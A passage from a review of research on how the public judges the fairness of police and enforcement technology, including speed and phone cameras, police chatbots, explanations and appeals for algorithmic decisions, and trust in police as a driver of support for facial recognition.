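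The study is small. If the photographs were evenly split, each went to about 58 Black respondents, so a gap of 16 percentage points is about nine people. A red-light camera also applies a fixed rule to a visible event, which is very different from estimating who might commit a crime. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same preference in the checking of welfare applications, a setting with actual AI but no police. Their Black participants preferred a Black official to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and other officials when no Black official was available. Participants in general thought AI was more efficient than officials but less able to treat applicants equitably.

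There is also little sign in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data that Black Americans favour machines in particular. Black participants rated the procedures as more accurate than other participants did (5.65 to 4.75), but the gap was narrower for the machine alone (5.34 to 4.68). Miller and Keiser's result seems to reflect attitudes to officers more than attitudes to cameras.

Advocates of traffic cameras have drawn on the same concern. In *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*, researchers told some members of a representative American sample that cameras reduce racial bias in traffic stops. The message multiplied the odds of supporting cameras by 1.88. If half of a group supported cameras without the message, about 65% would support them with it. The researchers did not tell participants about any particular camera or its location, so the message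 raised support for the idea of neutral enforcement, which a badly placed camera might not provide.

### Chatbots and phone cameras

More recent studies have moved from decisions made behind the scenes to software that replaces the person the public would otherwise deal with. In *‘To whom am I speaking?’*, Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025) had 640 people in the UK read an online chat in which a woman reports a crime to the police. Some read that the operator was a human called Robin, and others that it was a chatbot called Bobbybot. The messages were identical, including a five-minute wait in the middle. The crime was either graffiti or a burglary, and the operator either promised to send an officer as soon as possible or simply recorded the report.

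Readers rated Robin's treatment of Jane as fairer than Bobbybot's by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought Robin explained things more clearly and was more likely to go by the facts, so they did not see the chatbot as more neutral. (The abstract reports no difference in interpersonal treatment or neutrality, but the article's results show higher ratings for the human on the fairness scale and on deciding by the facts.) The outcome again mattered more than the operator. Sending an officer raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for having a human operator. The effect of sending an officer came mostly from the burglary reports.

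The size of the human advantage is uncertain because the researchers excluded people who mistook Robin for a machine. These were 65 of the 320 people who read a chat with Robin. Nobody mistook Bobbybot for a human, so the researchers dropped no one from that group for this reason. The people left in Robin's group had found the messages convincingly human and may have liked them better to begin with, so removing the others could have widened the gap.

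The seriousness of a case does not seem enough to explain when people want a person to decide. The preference for Robin was about as strong for graffiti as for burglary, which counts against the suggestion Hobson and colleagues made about patrols, that people insist on a human when more is at stake. A 2020 Dutch study by Araujo and others, described by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, also counts against it, because participants rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, as when a prosecutor decides whether to bring criminal charges.

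A study of enforcement cameras had a similar result to the chatbot study. Darwin (2026), in *Research Brief*, summarises the study of 292 Australian drivers, who thought it fairer for an officer than an AI camera to catch them using a phone, even when the offence and the penalty were the same. This seems to conflict with *For Me or Against Me?*, which reports six experiments outside policing. In those, people thought AI fairer than a human when the decision went against them, because they saw AI as unemotional, though the effect shrank when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI. A traffic fine also goes against the driver, so if the same explanation applied, the drivers should have thought the camera fairer.

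The newer police studies partly repeat the earlier pattern. In both, people rated software as less fair when it replaced the operator or officer they would have dealt with. When software advised an officer or worked out of sight, the earlier experiments found that it made British patrols seem less fair, but not British searches or American crime forecasts. People may mind losing contact with a person more than they mind a computer doing the calculation. This would fit Lind and Tyler's view that people look to an officer for recognition, but it rests on comparing separate studies in different countries. No experiment has yet directly compared replacing the person with replacing only the calculation.

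### The missing comparison

The experiments on searches, forecasts and crime reports vary whether a person or software makes the decision, without varying how fairly the decision-maker treats people. They can therefore show whether people rate a decision lower because software made it, but not whether a fairer process would make people accept it.

In a hypothetical experiment, people read a story in which the police fully explain a decision and hear the driver's side. They rate their acceptance of the decision at 5 out of 7 when an officer made it and at 4 when an algorithm did. The researchers then run the story again without the explanation or the hearing. If acceptance fell to 3 for the officer and 2 for the algorithm, the fair process would raise acceptance by two points for both, and procedural fairness would work for AI just as it does for people, though from a lower start. If acceptance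 fell to 3 for the officer but stayed at 4 for the algorithm, the fair process would do nothing for AI. An experiment that used only the first version of the story would find the same one-point gap in both cases.

Equal ratings for officer and machine, like those in the American policing story, are no more informative. People could rate the two the same while caring a great deal about how an officer treats them and not at all about how a program does.

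Bradford and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison. They found that readers who thought Jane had been treated fairly also thought the outcome fairer, and that this link was about as strong for the chatbot as for the human. They take this to mean that people notice fair treatment by machines but rate machines lower to begin with. But every reader of the chat saw the same treatment, like the drivers in the earlier example, so readers' general opinion of the police could explain the link. The researchers also asked about police legitimacy and willingness to cooperate but did not report the answers, so the article does not test the later steps of the theory.

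A second experiment from the same project is a partial exception. *INTERACT Briefing 2 public views on live chat* (Scottish Institute for Policing Research, 2024) describes an experiment that used only the burglary report and focused on politeness and respect, which are parts of how people are treated. To settle whether fairness carries over to AI, an experiment would have to vary both the treatment and the decision-maker, then ask whether people accept a decision that goes against them.

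Even with that design, readers would fill in what the story leaves out, as they usually do with vignettes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated the four arrangements differently for accuracy although the story gave no information about it, so the word "algorithm" changed more than who was making the decision. None of the experiments on patrols, forecasts or crime reports told people how often the software was wrong, or about whom. Hobson and colleagues came closest to giving readers performance data, by reporting the result of a single search or a single fall in crime, and that result affected judgements of fairness more reliably than the use of an algorithm did.

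## Do people feel fairly treated when a machine replaces the officer?

Speed cameras took over from officers long before police forces bought AI, so they offer the longest record of how people react when a machine catches them. British drivers have objected to the cameras for at least twenty years, and many of their objections are about fairness, even though a camera applies the same limit to every driver and can't get angry.

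### Too consistent

Helen Wells's *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop* (2008) found that many drivers thought speed cameras were too impartial, too neutral and too consistent. Wells read internet forums about speed enforcement, sat in on 20 sessions of a speed awareness course and ran focus groups with 29 drivers, including two groups of convicted drivers and two of professional drivers.

This complaint is strange if neutrality is one of the four parts of procedural fairness, but the law helps explain it. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a driver who exceeds the limit is guilty whether or not she meant to. A camera treats 34 mph past a school at home time the same as 34 mph on the same road at two in the morning. The drivers did not object to treating like cases alike, but they thought these cases were different because they cared about dangerous driving and saw speed as only a rough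 sign of it. They wanted to explain the circumstances to an officer, and they assumed that an officer would prosecute only people who were a serious danger.

Corbett and Grayson (2010), in *Speed limit enforcement as perceived by offenders*, found the same complaint in a postal survey of 1,115 British drivers, most of whom had penalty points on their licences. About half of them added comments. Some objected that cameras ignored the circumstances, and one wrote, "Cameras may not lie but they do not tell the whole story." Of the 927 comments from drivers with points, the largest group (15%) called the points system unfair.

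Another driver mistook a 30 mph limit for a 40 five times in a fortnight and collected 15 points. Twelve points in three years normally mean a ban. An officer who stopped this driver on the first day would presumably have mentioned the limit. The camera's readings may all have been correct, but its notices come by post a couple of weeks after each offence, so the driver learned of the mistake too late to slow down.

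Wells also offers a less flattering explanation of the complaints. In *Hands up who's a better than average driver?* (2008), a post for a university blog, she cites a statistic that 80% of drivers think they are better than average. They will feel that a limit set for the average driver punishes them for other people's lack of skill. She thinks this may also be why 70% to 90% of drivers tell pollsters they support speed cameras, since the cameras protect them from everyone else.

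Wells (2015), in *Getting around and getting on*, compared speed cameras with automatic number-plate recognition, which checks passing cars against police databases. British police promoted number-plate recognition as a way to catch uninsured drivers, drug dealers and terrorists. Like speed cameras, it monitors every motorist without giving them a chance to explain themselves. Yet it seems to have met much less resistance, though Wells notes that there has been little research on public opinion about it. If drivers objected mainly to not being heard, they should have objected to both systems. So some of the anger at speed cameras is probably anger at being caught, which drivers express as a complaint about procedure.

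### The same fine from an officer

One way to separate the two is to keep the fine the same and change who catches the driver. Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Camera or cop*, the phone-detection camera study that Darwin's research brief summarised. They asked 292 Australian drivers to imagine a fine for using a handheld phone, once from a police officer and once from a camera, and to answer seven questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5. Drivers rated the officer 4.12 for fairness and the camera 3.87. The table gives the officer's lead on each question in standard deviations.

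| What drivers rated | Officer's lead over the camera |
|---|---|
| Respect | 0.34 |
| Politeness | 0.32 |
| Listening | 0.30 |
| Confidence in a correct decision | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.22 |
| Chance to express their views | None |
| Trustworthy motives | None |

Drivers rated the officer only a quarter of a point fairer than the camera, and they rated the camera well above the scale's midpoint. They did not share the feelings of the people who wrote to Corbett and Grayson, perhaps because only six had ever been fined for phone use by an officer, and only three by a camera. Truelove and colleagues recruited them through social media, university mailings and a first-year psychology course, and nearly two-thirds were women. Each driver rated both methods in the same survey, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

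The drivers had more confidence that an officer would make the correct decision, although Truelove and colleagues know of no research comparing the accuracy of officers and cameras on this offence. In Queensland, as in New South Wales, a person checks the camera images before anyone sends a fine. Most phone fines no longer come from meeting an officer. In 2022, Australian cameras led to 312,945 phone fines, while officers issued 49,397.

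Truelove and colleagues also interviewed 26 Queensland officers about how they handle the offence. The officers said they ask drivers why they were on the phone, in case of an emergency. One driver claimed his wife's mother had just died. The officer asked for her name and the hospital, and the driver told him to just write the ticket. But several officers said they never let anyone off with a warning, because their manual classes phone use as a "life or death" offence. A few said they would make allowances, such as for a driver checking a map in a traffic jam.

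So for this offence, officers hardly ever use their discretion after listening to the driver, as Wells's drivers imagined they would. The driver gets a hearing, but it will almost certainly not change the result. If drivers know this and still prefer the officer, being heard must matter to them for its own sake, as Lind and Tyler argued. If they don't know it, they may be hoping for leniency, as Thibaut and Walker's account would suggest. The survey had no question that would distinguish these explanations.

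### What people give a machine credit for

The drivers in Truelove's survey saw no difference between an officer and a camera in voice, the chance to express their views, but they did think an officer would listen more. Truelove and colleagues suggest that many drivers don't realise an officer would let them explain. Drivers may also have been thinking of their right to contest the fine in court, which they have either way. If so, an online form or a court date can give people a chance to speak, but they judge separately whether anybody is paying attention.

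Readers rated the human operator, Robin, as more neutral than the police chatbot, Bobbybot, the opposite of what Bradford and colleagues had predicted. The odds of a reader agreeing more strongly that the police had gone by the facts were about 1.5 times as high for Robin, and the odds of agreeing more strongly that they had explained things clearly were about 1.8 times as high. The researchers think readers who liked Robin better probably rated him higher on everything.

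Drivers give speed cameras credit for consistency, even if Wells's drivers resented it. That consistency may also reduce speeding. Truelove and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of young Australian drivers by Bates, Allen and Watson, in which neutrality was the only one of the four parts of procedural fairness that predicted less speeding under camera enforcement. People may find it easier to believe that a device is neutral when it measures something than when it holds a conversation. If so, police chatbots would have more trouble seeming neutral than speed cameras do, but no study has tested this.

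In the phone survey, officers had their largest lead on respect, and Bradford and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers their chatbot. They suggest that a courteous officer recognises the other person as someone who deserves courtesy, but people doubt that a machine can recognise anyone, so the same polite sentence means less coming from a chatbot. This applies Lind and Tyler's theory to software and fits the results, but the researchers did not ask readers whether they thought Bobbybot was capable of respect. The fairness scale also combined nine questions, on matters such as dignity, impartiality and listening, into a single score, so the chatbot's deficit of a third of a standard deviation could have come from any of them.

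The type of crime affected that score more than the machine did. Readers rated the chat 0.42 standard deviations fairer when Jane, the victim, reported graffiti than when she reported a burglary, even though they had not yet learned whether the police would send anyone. A reply that seems adequate for graffiti apparently seems curt to someone whose home has just been burgled. In this experiment, a force would have raised its fairness score more by keeping burglary reports off the chat than by having a human answer it.

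People may also not realise that an operator is human. Bradford and colleagues suggest that the readers who mistook Robin for a machine simply assumed that a text chat is automated. The public may do the same, so a police force could pay for human operators and still have many people think they had talked to a bot.

Drivers rated the officer and the camera similarly on trustworthy motives. Since a camera has no motives, they were presumably rating the authority behind it, which is the same in both cases. The motive drivers usually suspect is money. In Corbett and Grayson's survey, 106 of the 927 comments said that cameras were just there to make money, and some drivers thought the police kept it. The police did not keep the money, but between 2002 and 2007 they and local authorities recovered the cost of the cameras from the fines, which probably added to the suspicion. Truelove and colleagues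 report that Facebook users have made the same accusation about officers who fine drivers for using a phone.

The placement of cameras feeds this suspicion. *Driver perceptions of police speed enforcement* (Soole, Lennon and Watson, 2008) reports on focus groups with 39 drivers in Queensland, where the authorities chose camera zones by crash history and public complaints. Many participants did not believe this. One woman said that the cameras were always near her home, where she had not known of an accident in 30 years. The drivers supported ordinary patrols more strongly than cameras, and their support for cameras depended on the police operating them in plain sight and being open about how they chose the sites. These findings suggest that the police would gain by explaining why they put cameras where they do.

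### In favour of the machine

Most of these complaints come from drivers who expect to benefit from an officer's discretion. Drivers who expect to suffer from it might see the camera's lack of discretion as an advantage. A camera cannot insult a driver or search her car, it removes the risk of a roadside argument turning violent, and it does not choose whom to photograph by race. The young Australian drivers whom Bates and colleagues interviewed for a 2020 study thought the police respected them and let them speak, but still did not think the police were neutral. According to Truelove and colleagues, they believed that officers treated them differently because they were male, because of the car they drove or because their plates marked them as new drivers.

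The best evidence that officers and cameras differ in whom they catch comes from Chicago. University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* describes a study that used mobile-phone location data to estimate the racial mix of drivers on individual roads, then compared it with police stops and camera tickets on those roads. Where half the drivers were Black, about 70% of the drivers police stopped were Black. Where half the drivers were white, fewer than 20% of those stopped were white. Cameras ticketed Black drivers only slightly more often than their share of the traffic would predict. Because the study compared drivers on the same roads, heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods cannot explain the gap. The camera figures are less certain than those for stops, because the researchers had to infer ticketed drivers' race from the neighbourhood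 to which the city posted the ticket.

Cameras that treat every driver alike can still burden some neighbourhoods more than others. In *Automated Stategraft*, Gipson Rankin, Moses and colleagues (2024) argue that speed and red-light cameras in the United States fall disproportionately on Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods and take money from people who can least afford it. This is compatible with the Chicago result, which concerns who gets a ticket on a given road, not which roads get cameras. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of speeding drivers and each camera catches 100 of them a week. If one neighbourhood has three cameras and the other has one, the first will receive three times as many fines.

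It is harder to establish whether people who have had bad experiences with officers feel more fairly treated by machines. Miller and Keiser found that Black Americans were more likely to prefer a red-light camera when the alternative was white officers. An experiment described in *Black and Blue* (2023) suggests a reason. Participants chose how fast to drive, knowing that they might get a ticket, and the expected cost of the ticket could not explain the difference in speed between Black and white participants. The researchers suggest that Black participants expected an encounter with an officer to be worse for them, apart from the fine, than white participants did. This difference was largest where the police department did not reflect the population. The experiment did not include a camera, but a camera would remove the encounter.

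Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* gives figures for the study mentioned earlier, which presented cameras as a remedy for racial bias. That message raised support from 57% to 71% among 1,468 American adults, and no group reacted against it. Support was 83% among people who disapproved of racial profiling and 61% among those who strongly approved of it. But the message presented cameras as a way to reduce both bias and contact with the police, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also grouped people by their opinions of profiling rather than by whether an officer had ever profiled them.

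These are all preferences between a camera and an officer. No study here asked people who had been badly treated by the police and then fined by a machine whether the machine had treated them fairly. A person could have good reason to want a camera, because they are relieved to avoid an officer, and still think that the fine was unjust and that nobody had listened.

The argument also works only for machines that keep officers away, such as phone cameras and red-light cameras. An area forecast or a face match sends an officer to someone, as when police in London stopped Shaun Thompson after a mistaken match. The officer can still be rude or lose his temper, and the person he stops may have no way to answer the suspicion he arrives with.

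## Do explanations, hearings and appeals make algorithmic decisions more acceptable?

A police force could offer someone in Shaun Thompson's position an explanation, a hearing or an appeal. Researchers have tested all three on algorithmic decisions, but only one set of experiments, on explanations, involved a police system. The experiments on hearings concerned courts and arbitration, and those on appeals concerned companies' decisions. Unlike the experiments that only replaced an officer with a machine, these varied the process, so they come closer to testing whether a fairer process makes AI decisions more acceptable.

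### Giving a reason

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses complaints about internet fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises people whether to file a report. Esther Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues at Utrecht University tested a mock version in two experiments, published as *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024). In the first, 717 people all received advice not to report. Some received no explanation. Others read how the algorithm had reached its advice, why this particular case did not count as fraud, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, the researchers also told some participants what they could do instead. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues describe the effect of this addition as "limited but real" in an earlier summary, *Trust in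 algorithmic recommendations* (2021).

Some researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. But Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* quotes Nieuwenhuizen as saying that giving a reason for the specific decision raised trust substantially, while describing the procedure raised it only a little. A police force can send everyone the same standard paragraph if any explanation will do, but it needs software that can supply case-specific reasons if people want to know why their own case was decided as it was.

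After the experiment, Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the real tool's messages to include specific reasons, for example that the police list the web shop as trustworthy or that the buyer has not waited long enough to report it. Under the old wording, 72% of people advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of those who read a reason did. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the real users had come to the police believing someone had cheated them, while the participants in the experiment had lost nothing.

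Following the advice is also good only if the advice itself is good. A poster from the same research project, ALGOPOL (2023), reports that police employees found the tool helpful for structuring information but its advice irrelevant to their work. An explanation could therefore raise the public's trust in advice that police employees find irrelevant. The predictive-policing study *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) instead aimed to make trust more appropriate, because people who trust a system too much may comply with it too readily.

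A force could also open its algorithm to inspection instead of explaining each decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared access to the algorithm with an explanation of its decision, using stories about a refused visa and about suspected welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official involved, though the effects did not hold up equally well in both stories. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on the study, lists a 2025 repeat by Fang and others, which again found that explanations raise trust but also found that access matters.

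The welfare story resembles policing more than the visa story does, because an official acts on a suspicion. It also resembles a real program, Smart Check, which Amsterdam piloted. Smart Check gave welfare applications a risk score and sent those with high scores to staff for extra scrutiny. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the program disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion, and the city suspended it after criticism.

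Explanations do not always raise trust. In *Trust in algorithms* (2025), a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, explainability did not appear to affect trust. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, found that explanations did not change Dutch police officers' trust in an AI system's advice. The results for the fraud tool may differ because its users had just asked the police a question, and the explanation answered it.

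### Which kind of reason?

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four ways to explain a computer model's decision, using stories about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and bank accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering. The decision always went against the person. In one story, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest price. It could tell her how much each fact about her counted, or how far each would have to change for her to qualify. It could also describe Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the next year, or give statistics about people of Sarah's age and sex.

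In an online experiment, 325 people each judged a dozen cases with one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. But when another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, they rated the explanation that compared the person with someone similar as the least fair. The difference was largest against the explanation that said what would have to change for a different outcome.

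Interviews with 19 people suggested why. Some objected to judging a person by what similar people had done. One person read that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen and complained that this gave "no information you can do anything with". Several were happier with a refusal if it showed the applicant how to get a different answer.

Police would find it hard to give the kinds of explanation people preferred. The honest explanation for a face-recognition stop is that the person looks like someone on a watchlist, which is a comparison with another case. Police could tell a resident of a heavily patrolled street that they would have left her alone if she lived elsewhere, but she can hardly act on that. The experiment that showed each person only one style of explanation is probably the better guide to a stop, where the person would also hear only one. It suggests that the wording would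 matter less than what had happened.

### A hearing before a machine

Legal scholars have come closest to the missing comparison described earlier, which varies both who decides and how fair the process is. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses his case. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, or a court denies him bail on a drugs charge or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decides, with or without a hearing. At the algorithm's hearing, he speaks to a computer, which transcribes his words and assesses his credibility and emotions. The decision is either interpretable, so anyone could follow the reasoning through a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply.

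A second experiment tested the same variations on 5,086 people, using only the bail case. They rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. That is about a third of a standard deviation, similar to the gap between Robin and Bobbybot. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 and an interpretable decision by 0.30. The hearing added 0.36 for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The first experiment had similar results.

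A fairer process helped the algorithm roughly as much as it helped the human, though the algorithm started from a lower score. This is the best evidence that procedural fairness can work for AI. If the effects of the two improvements add up, an algorithm that offers both would score about 4.4, the same as a human judge who offers neither. A human judge who offers both would score about 5.1.

Chen and colleagues call this way of making up the deficit "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if the human process being replaced is poor. Patrol planning may meet that condition, since an inspector who sends officers to a street does not give its residents a hearing. Roadside stops are less likely to meet it, because officers can already listen to the driver and explain the stop.

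Readers also said how accurate and thorough they thought the judge was, whether the judge understood John's perspective and whether John had a chance to make his case. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the algorithm's deficit than beliefs about understanding and voice did. This fits poorly with Lind and Tyler's view that people mainly want recognition, but the analysis again depends on Pósch's assumption. Every story also described the judge as highly accurate, whether human or machine, and readers did not entirely believe this about the machine.

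Chen and colleagues think evidence of superior accuracy might eventually close the gap. But publishing error rates could widen it for a face-matching system that makes more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities. The experiments also measured only whether readers thought the procedure was fair, not whether they would accept or obey the ruling in John's place.

### A human with the final say

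Courts can also keep a human judge and let an algorithm advise. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people read about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, participants saw the process as being as fair as a purely human one, even if the review was minimal. The gap in perceived fairness closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among some others. If people respond mostly to the presence of a human reviewer, a police force has little incentive to make the review thorough.

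A judge may still seem less legitimate for using AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) described judges to 1,800 Black, Hispanic and white participants. The judges made bail and sentencing decisions either with AI or on their expertise alone, and participants generally rated those who relied on expertise as more legitimate. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because one measured the perceived fairness of a procedure and the other the perceived legitimacy of a judge.

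In the study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. The study cites a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. As with the Black respondents who preferred a camera to white officers, the participants' favorable view of the AI may partly reflect distrust of the people it assists. But courts and police forces differ in other ways. A defendant already has a lawyer and a scheduled chance to speak, while someone police stop on the street has neither.

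### The right to appeal

Of the studies covered here, only *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) varied both the process and its result. Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys of American online workers, each with 384 to 538 people. Participants read 20 to 30 very short stories about decisions that companies make by computer, such as which songs to suggest, whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

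Some stories included a safeguard. The company notified people that a program had made the decision, assessed its impact, commissioned a yearly outside audit for bias, hired a professional to oversee it, or let people appeal to a review board. In the survey that mentioned safeguards but not results or suspect data, the appeal scored 4.5 points higher than a simple notice. The audit scored 3 points lower than the notice, and the overseer and the impact assessment each scored between 6 and 7 points lower.

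A human overseer lowered legitimacy here, which is surprising because a human reviewer closed the fairness gap for judges. The professional in these stories oversees the program, while the reviewing judge decides the case, and people may give credit only for deciding. Police forces should not assume that advertising an ethics assessment or a supervisor for their software will reassure people as a named officer who makes the decision might.

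The appeal helped most when the decision was bad for the person. Without a safeguard, participants rated good results 33 on average and bad results −4. With an appeal, the averages were 36 and 18, so the gap shrank by about half. This fits older research on human decisions, cited by Binns and colleagues, in which people cared more about the process when the result went against them.

Martin and Waldman also told some participants that the program had partly relied on the person's race or on the day of the week. Good results that relied on race averaged −34, and offering an appeal raised the average only to −25. A fair process did very little to make a decision acceptable when people thought its grounds were wrong. But participants knew that race was a factor only because the story mentioned it. Someone subject to a police forecast would seldom know what data went into it.

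### Process against outcome

The table shows each effect as a share of the full length of its rating scale, which makes the effects easier to compare. The comparison is rough because people use different scales differently. The court figures come from the 2022 bail experiment, and the company figures come from Martin and Waldman's surveys.

| Change | Setting | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
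| Adding a hearing | Court | 5% |
| Making the decision interpretable | Court | 5% |
| Replacing the algorithm with a human | Court | 10% |
| Offering an appeal instead of a notice | Companies | 4% |
| Giving a good result instead of a bad one | Companies | 14% |
| Using online activity as a factor instead of race | Companies | 20% |

For companies, a good result mattered about three times as much as the chance to appeal. The experiments on explanations and hearings don't allow this comparison because each kept the result the same. John Smith always lost, the customers in the study by Binns and colleagues were always refused, and the Dutch tool always gave the same advice. These experiments show that process can make an unfavourable decision more acceptable, but not whether a better result would have mattered more. In policing, Hobson and colleagues varied the result of a search but not the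 treatment, and a successful search was a success for the police, not for the person found carrying something.

Of the three safeguards, only explanations have a measured effect in a police setting, and there the person had come to the police for help. The tool did not identify suspects, and at worst it could advise users not to file a report. It is unknown whether an explanation would make a stop more acceptable to someone who had not asked for police attention. In all the other experiments, participants judged what a court, company or government had done to an imaginary person.

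Timing also makes these results hard to apply to policing. John Smith's hearing came before the ruling, when it could still change the result. A roadside hearing after a face match comes too late to prevent the stop. If the match is false, showing identification may end the stop but can't undo it. An appeal comes even later, and while it can cancel a fine, it can't restore time lost at the roadside or in a cell. In none of the studies discussed here were people who had been stopped or arrested because of an algorithm asked whether a reason, a hearing or an appeal made any difference to them.

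## Does acceptance of police AI come from trust in the police?

The people in these experiments read about how the system worked or how the decision was made, but most of the public knows far less. In January 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Only 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, while 33% knew hardly anything or had never heard of it (*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 2025). People who know so little have little basis for judging whether the process is fair, so they may rely on what they already think of the force using the system.

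If acceptance of police AI comes from trust in the police, the same software should be more or less acceptable depending on who runs it. Procedural fairness would still matter, but indirectly. Courteous treatment by officers would raise trust in the force, and people would extend that trust to its software. A force could win acceptance for a face-matching system this way without changing the system.

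### Trust and live facial recognition

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, examined whether trust in the police was linked to acceptance of the technology, using a survey of 1,092 Londoners that the London Policing Ethics Panel had used for a 2019 report. Just under 60% found police use of it acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Concern about privacy best predicted people's answers, but trust in the police, and especially belief in their legitimacy, seemed to ease that concern.

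Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford report in a blog post that opinions of the police predicted acceptance of the cameras much better than worry about crime. People who worry about crime have the most to gain from a system that catches criminals, so this suggests Londoners were judging the police more than the usefulness of the cameras. The researchers think the police earn trust through their daily conduct, and that a bad encounter damages it far more than a good one builds it. This adds a link to Tyler's chain, from legitimacy to the acceptance of new technology.

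The survey questioned people once, so Nagin and Telep's objection applies here too. A general respect for authority could lead someone both to trust the police and to welcome their cameras. Technology can also affect trust. In a 2019 experiment by Merola and others, people with high trust in the police expressed less trust after researchers mentioned number-plate readers.

The Home Office survey, which drew its sample at random from a national panel, shows how closely the two opinions go together.

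| Trust in the police | People surveyed | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 51 points. But 30% of the people with no trust in the police supported the technology and only 39% opposed it, so distrust alone does not determine whether people support it.

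The purpose of the cameras also made a large difference. In an area with a lot of crime, 79% thought live facial recognition was always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in an area with little crime. Of the 306 people who said that police should never use it to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when asked about particular offences. These answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that Londoners cared more about who used the technology than what it was for. However, the Home Office asked everyone about both kinds of area, which encourages people to draw a contrast. Only 37% accepted the cameras on residential streets, so some of those who approved of them in high-crime areas may have been picturing neighbourhoods other than their own.

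### The sheriff and the FBI

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues varied which police agency was considering the same AI tools. They ran the experiment with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read that either the local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering a tool that would either predict where crime was likely to occur or review cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half also read that the agency currently lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned critics' concerns about errors and privacy.

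People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. But support for the plan itself was nearly the same, averaging 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages are slightly below the middle of the scale.

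The researchers attribute the preference for the sheriff over the FBI to closeness, because a sheriff knows the community. Political party may explain as much of the preference. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by 0.64 points, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less, and most American sheriffs are Republicans. Readers may also have imagined that a sheriff would collect less data than the FBI, in which case the two groups were picturing different tools.

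Democrats' views don't fit the simple explanation that people accept police AI because they trust the police. Democrats felt about 16 points cooler towards the police than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, yet strong Democrats supported predictive policing more than strong Republicans (2.99 against 2.70). Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may like AI more in general, or may prefer a biased algorithm to a biased officer. The second possibility resembles Miller and Keiser's result for Black respondents who saw white officers. If so, some people find software attractive because they distrust the police.

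### Whether the agency can use the tool

Telling people that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully made no detectable difference to their support, their trust, or their willingness to pay taxes or share data. For the FBI, the estimates rule out a fall in support much larger than a tenth of a point. People judged sheriffs' offices no more harshly, though these offices usually have less money and expertise.

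Most safeguards depend on people with time and skills. A human reviewer who has had no training in comparing faces, or who has forty alerts to clear in an hour, will confirm matches without properly checking them. People are also needed to test the software for errors and notice when its performance gets worse. A force without these people can still publish a policy that promises human review. If the public doesn't react even when an agency admits that it lacks expertise, it is unlikely to react when an agency keeps quiet, and police chiefs then face little public pressure to spend money on making the safeguards work. Schiff and colleagues see this lack of public reaction as a barrier to accountability.

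The test was mild, though. In the story, the agency hoped to have the resources in the future, and some readers may have given it credit for honesty. The story also didn't describe any harm that might follow. People might have reacted more strongly to a reviewer who approved every match without looking.

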